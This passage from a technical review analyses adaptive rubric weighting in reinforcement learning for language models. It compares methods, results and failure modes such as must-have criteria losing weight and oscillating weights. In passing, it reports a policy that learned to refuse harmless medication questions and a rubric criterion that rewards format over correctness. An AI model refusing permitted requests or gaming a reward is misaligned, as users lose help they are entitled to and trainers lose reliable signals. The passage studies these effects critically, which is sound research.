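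The trainer then adds extra credit for the target capability. It takes each answer's average advantage across the question's capabilities and adds a multiple of the difference between the target's advantage and that average. The addition grows with the shortfall but can't exceed 45% of a reference scale based on the group's advantages. For the shortfall of 0.40, it is at most about 10%. The trainer drops the extra credit if it would reverse the order of two answers that the average and the target rank the same way, or if every answer has the same advantage on the target.

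Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 updates. Their method outscored ordinary rubric training by 2.55 points on ResearchQA, 1.82 on SQAv2 and 2.40 on GPQA Diamond. On 500 held-out questions from the dataset used for training, the gain was only 0.08. The next table gives results on a fixed set of 128 of those questions. RuscaRL, another baseline, puts rubric hints in the prompt and gradually withdraws them.

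| Method | Weakest capability, final score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric training | 47.06 | 54.31 |
| RuscaRL | 45.20 | 54.00 |
| Rubric-Structured RL | 49.43 | 55.40 |
| Without guided answers | 43.60 | 48.37 |
| Without extra credit | 42.21 | 48.48 |

The full method does best on both measures, but the ablations are hard to believe. Removing either part lowers its score by about 7 points overall and leaves it about 6 points below ordinary training, even though ordinary training has neither part.

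The guidance was also very weak. At the standard strength, it can't change any token's probability by more than about 16%. In a separate test on 900 questions, guided answers scored only 0.0017 higher than unguided ones on the target capability, measured from 0 to 1. An effect that small seems unlikely to account for the 7 points, and large variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation. In an earlier run of 50 updates, the method's weakest capability finished at 42.3, below RuscaRL's 44.9.

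### Teaching dead criteria and splitting saturated ones

*RuACT* treats the two kinds of criterion separately within each rollout group. For dead criteria, the trainer adds up to three of the highest-weighted ones to the prompt as hints and samples one guided answer. If this answer scores higher on the full rubric than all eight ordinary answers, a frozen copy of the policy becomes a teacher. Only the teacher sees the hints. Both models predict each next token of the best ordinary answer, and training moves the policy's predictions towards the teacher's. Unlike in RISE-RL, the policy never imitates the text of the guided answer.

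Only 45% of guided answers passed this test, and the share fell from 51% early in training to 43% near the end. Hints often improve the targeted criteria but worsen others. Without the test, the HealthBench score dropped from 38.57 to 37.45, while the score on the other medical benchmark hardly changed.

For a saturated criterion, another model proposes up to five finer criteria without seeing the answers. The trainer keeps at most three, and only those that some of the current answers meet and others miss. The original keeps half its weight, and the finer criteria share the other half. If the original has a weight of 6 and the trainer keeps three finer criteria, the original is worth 3 points and each finer criterion is worth 1. An answer that meets the original and two of the finer criteria earns 5 of the 6 points. Together, the original and finer criteria can't count for more than the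 rubric's author intended, which none of the failure-based formulas guarantees.

Of 93,523 proposed criteria, 64% received the same verdict on all eight answers and so could not distinguish between them. The trainer kept only 21% of the proposals. The share of proposals that all eight answers met rose from 43% to 54% during training, so the finer criteria were also becoming saturated.

The reweighting baseline modelled on POW3R multiplies each base weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the current pass rate, so a criterion's weight rises by at most 50%. The table shows averages over four medical and science benchmarks, with the second judge's scores in brackets.

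| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 45.04 (44.16) | 56.52 (55.95) |
| Reweighting | 45.27 (44.25) | 57.28 (56.30) |
| Teaching dead criteria only | 46.29 (45.15) | 57.59 (56.99) |
| Splitting saturated criteria only | 46.98 (46.12) | 57.34 (57.06) |
| Both | 47.17 (46.29) | 59.12 (58.62) |

The full method beats reweighting by 1.9 and 1.8 points, with similar margins from the second judge. But with the larger model, the main judge scores each half alone barely above reweighting, and 60% of the combined lead comes from ResearchQA. All the methods ran for the same number of steps with a single random seed, and the comparison did not control for the extra computation.

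DAPO-style sampling, a simpler alternative that discards groups with tied rewards, averaged 47.78 on the two medical benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model. *RuACT* reports 48.23 for its own method and 45.59 for GRPO, so DAPO-style sampling achieved more than 80% of that method's improvement over GRPO.

The clearest evidence about dead criteria comes from 931 that the untrained model never met in its original samples. After training with GRPO, the model met 35.0% of them in at least one of eight unprompted answers. The figure was 38.8% with teaching and 42.9% with the full method. Many dead criteria therefore become reachable as the policy improves in other ways. The full method's advantage was much larger on criteria that the untrained model could meet with a hint (5.5 points) than on the rest (1.1 points). Before using guidance, a trainer can check whether a hint helps by adding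 the criterion to the prompt and seeing whether the pass rate rises.

### A critic that looks for mistakes

The methods described so far start from a list of criteria. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model, the critic, to find something wrong with each answer. The critic names a claim in a biography that is probably false, or proposes a test that a program will probably fail. An external validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia or runs the test. The answer earns 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the critic earns the opposite. Both models learn from pairs of successful and unsuccessful outputs.

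In theory, this puts all the weight on each answer's worst criterion. The approach works here, although *Focal Reward* found that emphasizing an answer's lowest-scoring criterion did worse than fixed weights. One reason may be that the critic is imperfect. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model made about 12 false claims in an eight-sentence biography, so a perfect critic would fail almost every answer. A critic that picked a claim at random would instead pass an answer with a probability equal to the answer's share of true claims, which gives a usable signal from the start.

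The biography experiments used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. With Qwen3-8B and eight sentences, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and produced slightly more correct claims per biography (25.1 compared with 24.3), but it needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. The training validator also calculated the test scores, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both training and test results.

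For programming, Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems, while the baselines used about 22,000. The critic-based method averaged 53.2 and 56.6 with two 7-billion-parameter models. Reinforcement learning on the dataset's own tests averaged 52.3 and 55.9, and it ran about 40 times as many tests.

The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it during the programming runs, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. With a frozen critic, biographies from the 4-billion-parameter model were slightly more accurate (82.5% correct, versus 81.7% with a trained critic), but they contained only 17.8 correct claims instead of 21.6 because the policy had learned to say less. A critic that checks only the claims an answer contains cannot directly penalize omissions, whereas a fixed rubric can require specific content. When the validator's verdicts were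 random, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria to the rubric during training. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model uses web search results to write an initial rubric for most prompts, and these criteria stay in place throughout. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's searches and answers, then writes positive and negative criteria. The positive ones reward useful findings that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and the negative ones penalize faults such as copying sources word for word.

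After scoring the answers, the trainer drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. This is a form of contrast weighting in which each added criterion is either kept or dropped.

New positive criteria usually describe something that at least one answer has already done, so they are likely to be mixed. For the same reason, they help the policy repeat the best things it has already done but don't solve the problem of dead criteria.

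In an ablation, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average over three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. That is a modest part of the total improvement, since the full training run, which used 27,000 GPU hours, raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

The quality of the initial rubric also mattered. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average score was 56.7 with search-based criteria, 55.6 with criteria written without a search and 54.8 with one general rubric. The starting model scored 54.7. Almost all the improvement with search-based criteria came from SQAv2, a test of scientific literature reviews, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8.

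The method doesn't depend on a stronger model to write and judge the criteria. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, for both jobs, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when they used the GPT models.

### What these methods cost

Reweighting a fixed list of criteria requires no new answers or verdicts. Rubric-Structured RL samples 50% more answers than ordinary training because of its diagnostics, and RISE-RL doubles the number while it uses guidance. DR Tulu uses another model to read every group of answers and write criteria. RLAC runs fewer checks but requires training the critic.

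The methods also differ in who decides what counts. Guided answers leave the rubric unchanged, so scores can be compared throughout training. Finer criteria keep the weights but let a model decide what "better" means within each requirement. Evolving rubrics and critics introduce criteria that nobody reviews before they affect training. A rise in reward may then reflect easier criteria, and Shao and colleagues found that higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark scores.

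## Keeping human priorities while the weights move

Reweighting can change what the policy learns to do, even though every criterion stays as written. If a policy can meet all the criteria at once, every set of positive weights has the same best result, and reweighting affects only which criteria improve first. If meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, the weights determine the compromise between them.

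### How the goal changes

Suppose the trainer multiplies each base weight wₖ by (1 − pₖ)^γ, where pₖ is the criterion's pass rate. The weights are constants within a single step, so the update follows

Σₖ wₖ (1 − pₖ)^γ ∇pₖ

where ∇pₖ is the direction that raises pass rate k fastest. The same direction gives the fastest reduction in

Σₖ wₖ (1 − pₖ)^(γ+1)

With γ = 0, which means fixed weights, this is the weighted sum of the failure rates, and reducing it is the same as raising the average reward. With γ = 2, every failure rate is cubed, so reducing a frequent failure counts for far more than reducing a rare one. Both goals have the same best policy if it can bring every failure rate to zero, but otherwise they usually don't. (This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the extra emphasis that *Focal Reward* puts on better answers.)

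For example, a length limit might leave room for either a must-have with weight 5 or a nice-to-have with weight 2, but not both. With fixed weights, the best policy always includes the must-have. With γ = 1, the two training weights become equal when the policy includes the must-have 71% of the time, so training doesn't raise the rate further. With γ = 2, they become equal at 61%. The policy would then leave out the must-have in about four answers out of ten, although nobody decided to lower its priority.

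### A must-have falls behind

A similar reversal can happen without a direct conflict. Suppose the must-have has a base weight of 5 and a saturation of 90%, and the nice-to-have has a base weight of 2 and a saturation of 30%. The squared-shortfall factor in *Focal Reward* gives

- must-have: 5 × 0.1² = 0.05
- nice-to-have: 2 × 0.7² = 0.98

The must-have criterion started with 2.5 times the weight of the nice-to-have and now has about a twentieth of the nice-to-have's weight. Rescaling the weights to their old total of 7 gives the must-have 0.34 and the nice-to-have 6.66, but doesn't change their ratio.

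The nice-to-have criterion starts to outweigh the must-have long before the policy has mastered the must-have. If the nice-to-have's saturation stays at 30%, this happens once the must-have's saturation passes 56%, or 72% with γ = 1.

In *Focal Reward*, the fifth of criteria with the least room for improvement held about 30% of the total weight under GPT-4o's fixed weights and about 6% after reweighting. GPT-4o had given some of its largest weights to things the models already did well. Much of the weight that reweighting moved therefore came from criteria that GPT-4o had rated as important.

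This matters for skills the policy has already learned. A fully saturated criterion cancels under either scheme, so fixed weights maintain the skill by penalizing occasional lapses. If one answer in eight misses the must-have, that answer loses 5 points under fixed weights. A squared rule based on plain pass rates reduces the loss to 0.08 points, which the answer can more than recover by meeting the nice-to-have. *Focal Reward* can reduce the loss further. If the lapse puts the answer last in the base ranking, that answer counts for 2% of the saturation estimate, and the must-have's weight before rescaling is about 0.002.

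The weight on a must-have criterion recovers as the policy gets worse at meeting it, so the rule responds only after performance has begun to drop. *Focal Reward* reports stable pass rates on easy criteria, which is reassuring about typical skills. But easy criteria are not necessarily the important ones, and the paper does not report separate pass rates for must-haves.

### Small steps within limits

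*MetaRubric* tries to prevent reversals by changing the weights of whole groups of criteria slowly and within limits. Every criterion belongs to one of four severity classes. In the published HealthBench settings, the base weights are 4 for nice-to-have, 5 for should-have, 6 for must-have and 8 for contraindication, which covers dangerous mistakes. The method pairs each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and labels each criterion by how the change affects it. Criteria with the same severity and label form a group.

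The trainer multiplies the base weight by exp(τ), where τ is the group's adjustment and starts at zero. After each stage of training, it updates the adjustments as follows:

1. Sample up to 96 of the policy's answers, at most one per prompt, and grade every criterion as pass or fail. This pass is separate from the training reward, which is useful because *MetaRubric* also finds that judges often credit content that is missing from an answer.
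2. Calculate each group's failure rate L. Average first over the criteria in an answer, then over answers and finally over prompt pairs, so that long rubrics don't dominate.
3. Add 0.1 × (L − L̄) to τ, where L̄ is the average failure rate over all groups.
4. Limit every τ to between −0.182 and +0.182, which keeps each weight between 83% and 120% of its base weight.
5. Shift the adjustments so that they average zero, and keep the weights in order of severity among criteria with the same label.

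Centring after clipping can push an adjustment past its limit, so the trainer has to make sure that all the conditions hold together.

If must-haves fail 10% of the time, nice-to-haves fail 70% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, one update changes their weights from 6 and 4 to 5.82 and 4.12. After seven such updates, both adjustments reach their limits and the weights are 5.0 and 4.8. Most of the gap is gone, but must-haves still count for slightly more.

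The small step also limits the effect of noisy measurements. With ten independent verdicts on a group that fails half the time, the measured failure rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, but an error of that size changes the weight by only about 1.6%. The small step does not correct errors that the judge makes consistently. GPT-5.4-mini does both the training grading and the separate pass, so the two can share mistakes.

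### Why clipping is not enough

The limit in step 4 is the logarithm of the smallest ratio between neighbouring base weights, here 6/5. Neighbouring classes can still swap order under this limit, because both weights can move at once. Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The limit is then log 2, which allows any weight to double or halve, so a should-have can rise from 2 to 4 while a must-have falls from 4 to 2. To prevent this by clipping alone, the limit would have to be less than half the smallest gap between the logarithms of the base weights.

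The actual settings have the same problem. A should-have can rise from 5 to 6 while a must-have falls from 6 to 5. The severity rule in step 5 prevents this, but only for criteria with the same label. A should-have whose correct answer depends on the changed fact could still outweigh a must-have that applies to both versions of the prompt. Classes two steps apart can't swap order, because a nice-to-have can reach at most 4.8 and a must-have can't fall below 5.

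The base weights also shrink the differences between the original priorities before any adaptation. HealthBench physicians gave criteria up to 10 points, but the highest class here counts only twice as much as the lowest.

### Freezing the weights and the wording

*MetaRubric* also revises the wording of criteria during training, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the new wording agrees better with reference judgments on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

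The next table compares versions of the method with simpler training. The HealthBench-Hard column gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on difficult health conversations, and the MMOral-OPG column gives Qwen3-VL-4B's score on questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| *MetaRubric*, weights and wording frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
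| Final rubric used from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full *MetaRubric* | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Freezing the weights and the wording together lowered scores by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.40 on MMOral-OPG. Freezing only the wording lowered scores more than freezing only the weights on HealthBench-Hard, but less on MMOral-OPG.

These losses are weaker evidence for adaptation than they appear, because the frozen version also scored below ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks. It did so even though it kept the method's other additions, including checks that answers contain what they get credit for. Either those additions do harm without adaptation, or scores vary a lot between training runs. Each configuration used one random seed, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Dr. GRPO, which has no adaptive weights, scored slightly higher than the full method on HealthBench-Hard and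 0.63 points lower on MMOral-OPG.

The retraining experiment tests whether the benefit comes from ending up with a better rubric. If it does, training a new policy with the final rubric from the start should recover most of the improvement. This retraining recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain over the untrained model on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on MMOral-OPG. Ordinary GRPO achieved 41% and 45% of that gain, respectively.

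*MetaRubric* interprets this as evidence that the order of changes matters, since requirements that suit a policy late in training may not suit it at the beginning. If so, adaptation usefully changes the order of learning. But the final rubric has new wording as well as new weights. The method revised the wording or label of 45.2% of HealthBench criteria and 60.6% of the dental-image criteria, so the test can't show which changes made the final rubric a poor starting point. A cleaner experiment would test the final weights with the original wording, and the original weights with the final wording.

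If these runs used the published limits, no weight could change by more than a fifth, so the weights alone are unlikely to explain the result. However, the runs may not have used those limits. The HealthBench settings allow at most one proposed revision per stage. Even if a new stage began after every update, that would permit roughly 1,300 revisions over three passes through the data, far fewer than the 4,727 revised criteria. An example in the paper also changes a penalty from −6 to −8, which exceeds the 20% limit.

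### Anchors and a reward budget

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects part of the rubric directly. Language models analyse each answer, summarize the problems in a batch and search a record of earlier training steps for similar ones. GPT-5.1 then edits the rubric, and can create, reword, delete, merge, split or reweight criteria. No formula sets the weights. Across three runs, 32% of the 3,480 edits changed a weight.

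The system has two safeguards. *Anchor* criteria have fixed wording and stay in the rubric throughout training. A budget limits the positive weights to a total of 5 and the negative weights to a total of −5, and the model must meet it by changing only the non-anchor criteria. In the published examples that mark an anchor, its weight stays at 1.00. An anchor with that weight would keep at least a fifth of the total positive weight, however many criteria the model adds.

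In one example, a patient who has missed a dose of amoxicillin asks whether to double the next one. The policy had learned to refuse such questions because the rubric gave several rewards for caution. The update cut the reward for recommending a doctor or pharmacist from 0.75 to 0.40 and the reward for cautious language from 0.50 to 0.25. It added a reward of 0.90 for giving standard guidance with warning signs and a penalty of 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without offering next steps. Despite these large changes, safety remained nearly as important, since the anchor against harmful advice kept its weight and its share of the positive weight fell only from 25% to 23%.

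In a chemistry example, the anchor gives 1 point for the correct equation, but after the update another criterion gives 3.5 points for putting a complete final answer in a single, properly labelled block. That criterion's wording doesn't require the answer to be right, so an incorrect answer in the right format can earn more than a correct answer without the block. Fixing the anchor's weight doesn't help much if the criteria around it can outweigh it. Both rubrics also exceed the budget, with positive weights totalling 6.5 before the update and 5.7 afterwards.

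Mastered skills can also keep some protection through overlapping criteria. In another example, the policy reliably produces exactly three short bullet points, so the update cuts the weight of the criterion for that format from 1.00 to 0.25. A broader criterion for following all of the user's explicit constraints still has a weight of 1.00, so an answer with the wrong number of bullet points now loses 1.25 points instead of 2.00. If the policy reliably met both criteria, the squared-shortfall rule would cut both weights.

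### Better rubrics or better timing

Wu and colleagues ran a similar retraining test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got a very different result from *MetaRubric*. When all the prompts in a domain shared one rubric, accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 38.9% with the initial rubric, 40.9% with the final rubric used from the start, and 41.2% with the rubric changing during training. On HealthBench, training with either the final or the changing rubric gave a score of 35.5, compared with 33.7 for the initial rubric. Across seven benchmarks, the final rubric achieved 70% to 100% of the changing rubric's improvement over the initial one. When every prompt had its own rubric, the range was 76% to 100%.

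So most of the benefit in these runs seems to come from the content of the final rubric, not the order in which it developed. How often the system updated the rubric also made little difference. On six of the seven benchmarks, scores varied by at most 0.7 points across update intervals of one to eight steps.

The two retraining tests use different starting points. *MetaRubric* measures gains from an untrained model, while AMARIS measures them from a model trained on the initial rubric. This difference doesn't explain why the results disagree, because the final rubric in *MetaRubric* scored lower than the frozen initial one. The quality of the initial rubrics may matter more. *MetaRubric* began with physicians' criteria for the health conversations, which left less to improve than AMARIS's initial rubric, which a model wrote after seeing one batch of answers. *MetaRubric* and AMARIS both change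 weights and wording together, so neither test isolates adaptive weighting.

The priorities in the AMARIS rubrics also drift over a long run. The table gives the average number of active criteria of each type in a sample of steps.

| Type of criterion | Steps 1–80 | Steps 321–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.95 | 3.85 |
| Safety | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| Bonus qualities, such as examples or alternative views | 1.05 | 6.55 |
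| All types | 20.10 | 22.75 |

Safety criteria fell from 20% of the rubric to 10%, while bonus criteria rose from 5% to 29%. These percentages are based on the number of criteria, not their weights, so the change in actual influence could be larger or smaller. Wu and colleagues describe the shift as a move from basic compliance to higher quality, which may be right if the policy retains the basics. Higher benchmark averages don't show whether the policy became less careful about safety.

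### Limits that preserve an ordering

Reweighting cannot reverse the order of two criteria if the largest factor the scheme can apply, divided by the smallest, is less than the ratio of their base weights. In *MetaRubric*, the factors can differ by a ratio of 1.44, which is more than the ratio between neighbouring severity classes but less than the ratio between classes two steps apart. In POW3R, the factors can differ by a ratio of 2.24, so a 5-point criterion always outweighs a 2-point one but may not outweigh a 4-point one.

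The table shows the weights, before any rescaling, that several rules give to the must-have that 90% of answers meet and the nice-to-have that 30% meet.

| Rule | Must-have | Nice-to-have | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Base weight × shortfall | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| Base weight × squared shortfall | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SAW with priority multipliers of 5 and 2 | 1.67 | 3.06 | 0.55 |
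| POW3R, both criteria in one category | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| *MetaRubric* at its limits, base weights 6 and 4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.04 |

A separate priority multiplier, as in SAW, can by itself fail to preserve the order of human priorities, because the adaptive part can outweigh it. POW3R preserves the order better, partly because it responds to disagreement between answers and partly because it blends the result with the original weight.

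POW3R gives each category the same total weight, which also prevents weight from moving from safety to style if these are separate categories. But equal totals can override the original priorities as early as the first step, because a category with a single 10-point safety criterion has the same influence as one with a single 1-point style criterion.

A minimum weight offers some protection if it is large enough. In the example with base weights of 5 and 2, a minimum of 40% of the base weight would be just enough to stop the nice-to-have from overtaking the must-have. The constant in *CompoWorld* is only 0.01, so a mastered criterion keeps about 2% of the weight of one that half the answers meet. *CompoWorld* also has no base weights, and neither does DIVA as Yazdani and colleagues implement it, since their version replaces the rubric's points entirely with the variance of the verdicts. Such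 rules can suit a rubric whose requirements all matter equally, but they discard any priorities the rubric had.

Tyagi and colleagues score finished models with the original weights. This is a sensible check for any adaptive scheme, but a single total score can still hide a decline on an important criterion. If the pass rate falls from 90% to 80% on the must-have criterion and rises from 30% to 60% on the nice-to-have one, the weighted score rises by 0.1 points, because the must-have criterion loses 0.5 and the nice-to-have one gains 0.6. Reporting pass rates separately for each severity class would reveal the decline.

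## Oscillating weights

Adaptive weights form a feedback loop. The trainer calculates them from the policy's performance, the next update changes that performance, and the weights change again. When two criteria compete, the policy can settle at a compromise or swing back and forth between them. The outcome depends mainly on whether the weights accumulate past failures and how strongly each update responds to the weights.

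### Weights without a memory

In the earlier four-answer example, one answer asks for the user's location (criterion C) and the other three explain when to seek urgent care (criterion D). Suppose every answer keeps meeting exactly one of these criteria, perhaps because a length limit leaves no room for both. Let x be the share of answers that meet C, which starts at 25%. The share that meets D is then 1 − x.

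If the weights of C and D add up to 1, the average reward from the two is w_C x + w_D (1 − x). A plain policy-gradient step changes the log-odds of C, ln(x/(1 − x)), by

η x(1 − x)(w_C − w_D)

where η is the step size. So x rises while C has the larger weight and falls while D does.

Rules like the one in *Focal Reward* recalculate the weights from the current shortfalls, which are 1 − x for C and x for D. Under the simple additive rule, w_C − w_D = 1 − 2x, so every update pushes x towards one half, and the push weakens as x gets closer. Near one half, each update multiplies the remaining distance by about 1 − η/8. Between η = 8 and η = 16, x overshoots one half but still settles there, and above 16 the swings grow. Squaring the shortfalls doubles the pull near one half, which halves these limits to 4 and 8.

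### Weights with a memory

*MetaRubric* instead adds each stage's excess failures to a stored log-weight. Such a rule changes ln(w_C/w_D) by α(1 − 2x) after every step, where α sets how fast the weights change. The table shows one full cycle, starting from equal weights, with α = η and very small steps.

| Point in the cycle | Share of answers meeting C | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% |
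| One | 50% | 93% |
| Two | 75% | 50% |
| Three | 50% | 7% |
| Back to the start | 25% | 50% |

At point one, the policy fails both criteria equally often, so the weights stop changing. But C still has 93% of the weight because of earlier failures, so x keeps rising. C's weight falls only while answers fail D more often than C, and x has reached 75% by the time the weights are equal again. The process then repeats with the roles of C and D swapped, and x falls.

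In the limit of very small steps, x circles one half forever, because the quantity

α/(x(1 − x)) − η ln(w_C w_D)

never changes. The first term is smallest when x is one half, and the second is smallest when the weights are equal. At the balance point both would be at their minimum, so no path that starts elsewhere can reach it.

With larger steps, the order of the updates matters. The swings grow if the trainer updates the policy and the weights together from the old values, but swings around the balance point stay about the same size if it first updates the policy and then measures new answers. In real training, the penalty for drifting away from the reference copy can reduce the swings, as can any chance for the policy to learn answers that meet both criteria.

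### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes overshooting more likely. As in the original group of four answers, the size of the gap between the weights of C and D cancels out, so only which weight is larger matters. If a share p of a group meets C, each of those answers gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) when C has the larger weight and −√((1 − p)/p) when D does.

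Suppose 9 of 16 answers meet only criterion C and the other 7 meet only criterion D. The additive rule gives C a weight of 0.44 and D a weight of 0.56. Before division by the standard deviation, the answers that meet D have an advantage of +0.07 and the others have −0.05. The division changes these advantages to +1.13 and −0.88, the same values they would have if D had all the weight.

The push therefore no longer weakens as x approaches one half, so x overshoots and then reverses. The size of the overshoot depends on how often the trainer refreshes the weights. If each update moves x by one percentage point, x stays within about a point of one half when the trainer refreshes the weights at every step, but it can move tens of points past one half before the push reverses when the trainer refreshes them every 50 steps.

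Calculating the weights separately for each group makes the switch more gradual than pooling them over a whole batch, which reverses the push in every group at once. At x = 55%, about 56% of groups of 16 contain more answers that meet C than D, 26% contain more that meet D than C, and the rest are tied. Groups push in opposite directions, so the average push still shrinks near one half.

Experiments confirm that the division can cancel a weight. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text simulation and added a small reward for predicting what the agent would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, this reward accounted for most of the differences between attempts, and the division magnified them. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about the same size, and the success rate ended at 1% or lower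 in every run. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the extra reward.

Dropping the division also has risks, however. When Liu and colleagues dropped it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a tool-calling task, 0% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy barely changed, at 29.3% without the division and 30.2% with it. A reward with a small range apparently had too little influence when the total was not rescaled.

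### Taking turns and losing skills

Changing weights are harmless if the policy keeps what it has learned. In the tool-calling runs with SAW, correctness levelled off, then format improved without correctness falling. Adaptive weights also don't always oscillate. In the runs of Lu and colleagues, the weight on accuracy kept growing.

Oscillating weights are harmful when a pass rate drops each time its criterion loses weight, so that the policy has to relearn the same skill repeatedly. The example of C and D is the worst case, because every gain on one criterion is an equal loss on the other. An overall score wouldn't reveal this oscillation, because with equal base weights the average reward from C and D is 0.5 at every point in the cycle, while the share of answers that ask for a location swings between 25% and 75%.

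Detecting oscillation requires separate pass rates for each criterion at several checkpoints. Comparing the timing of these rates with that of the weights can also help distinguish two kinds of weighting. Weights calculated from current shortfalls peak when the shortfall does, while accumulated weights peak about a quarter of a cycle later, when the shortfall has fallen to its balance level.

### Weighting the worst task

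In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran into unstable weights while training one model on several tasks. Their weights apply to whole tasks instead of criteria within an answer. A task's weight determines its share of the training prompts, and each rollout group comes from a single task, so GRPO's division doesn't cancel the weight. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (working out a rule from three examples).

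Their strictest version tries to maximize the score on the worst task. The trainer stores a number ξₖ for every task and makes the weights zₖ proportional to exp(ξₖ). After each step, it changes ξₖ by

−β zₖ(Jₖ − J̄)

where Jₖ is the task's average reward, J̄ is the weighted average over tasks and β is a step size. A task below the average gains weight at every step, as with the accumulating rule for C and D. The weight on the worst task quickly rose to nearly 1, then jumped to another task when that one became the worst. Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps.

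Some of this behaviour follows from the objective. For a fixed policy, the weights that minimize the weighted score put all the weight on the lowest-scoring task, even if it trails the next one by only a tenth of a point. The exponential speeds up the collapse onto one task because small differences in ξ build up over many steps.

#### Why the GRPO loss can't measure weakness

Many earlier methods for protecting the weakest group raise the weight of whichever group has the highest training loss. This fails with GRPO because equal rewards give zero advantages, so a prompt whose answers are all wrong or all right contributes nothing to the loss (apart from the drift penalty). A task the policy fails completely can therefore look like one it has mastered. Ramesh and colleagues avoid the problem by using the average reward to update the weights and the GRPO loss only to update the policy.

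#### Counting recent improvement

To steady the weights, they replace Jₖ in the formula with

sₖ = Iₖ + λJₖ

where Iₖ is the change in the task's GRPO objective produced by the latest update, and λ sets how much the reward level counts. Suppose two tasks both have an average reward of 0.3 and λ is 0.25. If one has just improved by 0.1 and the other hasn't improved at all, their signals are 0.175 and 0.075, so weight moves towards the task that is stuck.

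A task with a large weight usually improves quickly, which raises its signal, so it can start to lose weight while its score is still the lowest and before the stored numbers have grown far apart. A task's changes over time add up to roughly its current level, so the stored number now responds directly to present performance as well as to accumulated past performance. In the example of C and D, a term like this would make x spiral in towards one half.

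#### Filling the batches

A task's weight has little effect if most of its prompts give no training signal. When Ramesh and colleagues used adaptive weights alone, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the prompts that affected the update. A task underrepresented in this way stays behind, so its weight keeps climbing.

Their sampler corrects for this:

1. Draw a target number of prompts for each task according to the weights.
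2. Generate answers to more prompts than needed, with extra prompts for tasks that often give no signal. If 80% of a task's prompts usually give none, it gets five times its normal share before rescaling, which is the maximum.
3. Discard prompts whose answers all have equal rewards.
4. Generate more prompts for the tasks that are still short of their targets, up to a set number of rounds.

In one comparison, removing the rule that enforces the targets raised ARC's average target weight from 0.43 to 0.63 but lowered its actual share of the useful batch from 0.43 to 0.36. Accuracy on ARC fell from 64.8% to 62.4%.

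#### Results and costs

The table gives accuracy in the three-task experiment. DAPO, like the full method, discards prompts that give no signal.

| Training | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| New sampler with equal fixed weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method, with λ = 0.25, reached 58.8% on the worst task, 28 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. The sampler with fixed weights produced 24 of the 28 points gained over GRPO, and adaptive weights added the other four. Without the sampler, adaptive weights lowered average accuracy by eight points.

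With nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of the three), the full method reached 46.3% on the worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. This required λ = 1.2, the strongest emphasis on low scores that Ramesh and colleagues tried. Raising λ steadily improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average, as the gains became concentrated on the hard Zebra puzzles. Small values of λ improved results on the hard tasks relative to DAPO but worsened them on the easy ones.

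The gain was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, whose worst-task scores were 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with the full method. In the smaller experiments, each task had 200 test questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A 6-point lead over DAPO on one task could partly be luck, but the lead appears in every experiment.

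In the three-task experiment, the method also reached 50% on the worst task in 39 hours, compared with 98 for DAPO, even though each of its steps took 10% longer.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested an extreme form of turn-taking, training on the three task families one after another for 240 steps each. Accuracy on the earlier families fell once training moved on, and the size of the drop depended on the order. The best such run scored 41.1% on its worst task. Swings in the weights are therefore riskier when each one lasts long enough for the policy to forget earlier tasks.

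### Weights that enforce a target

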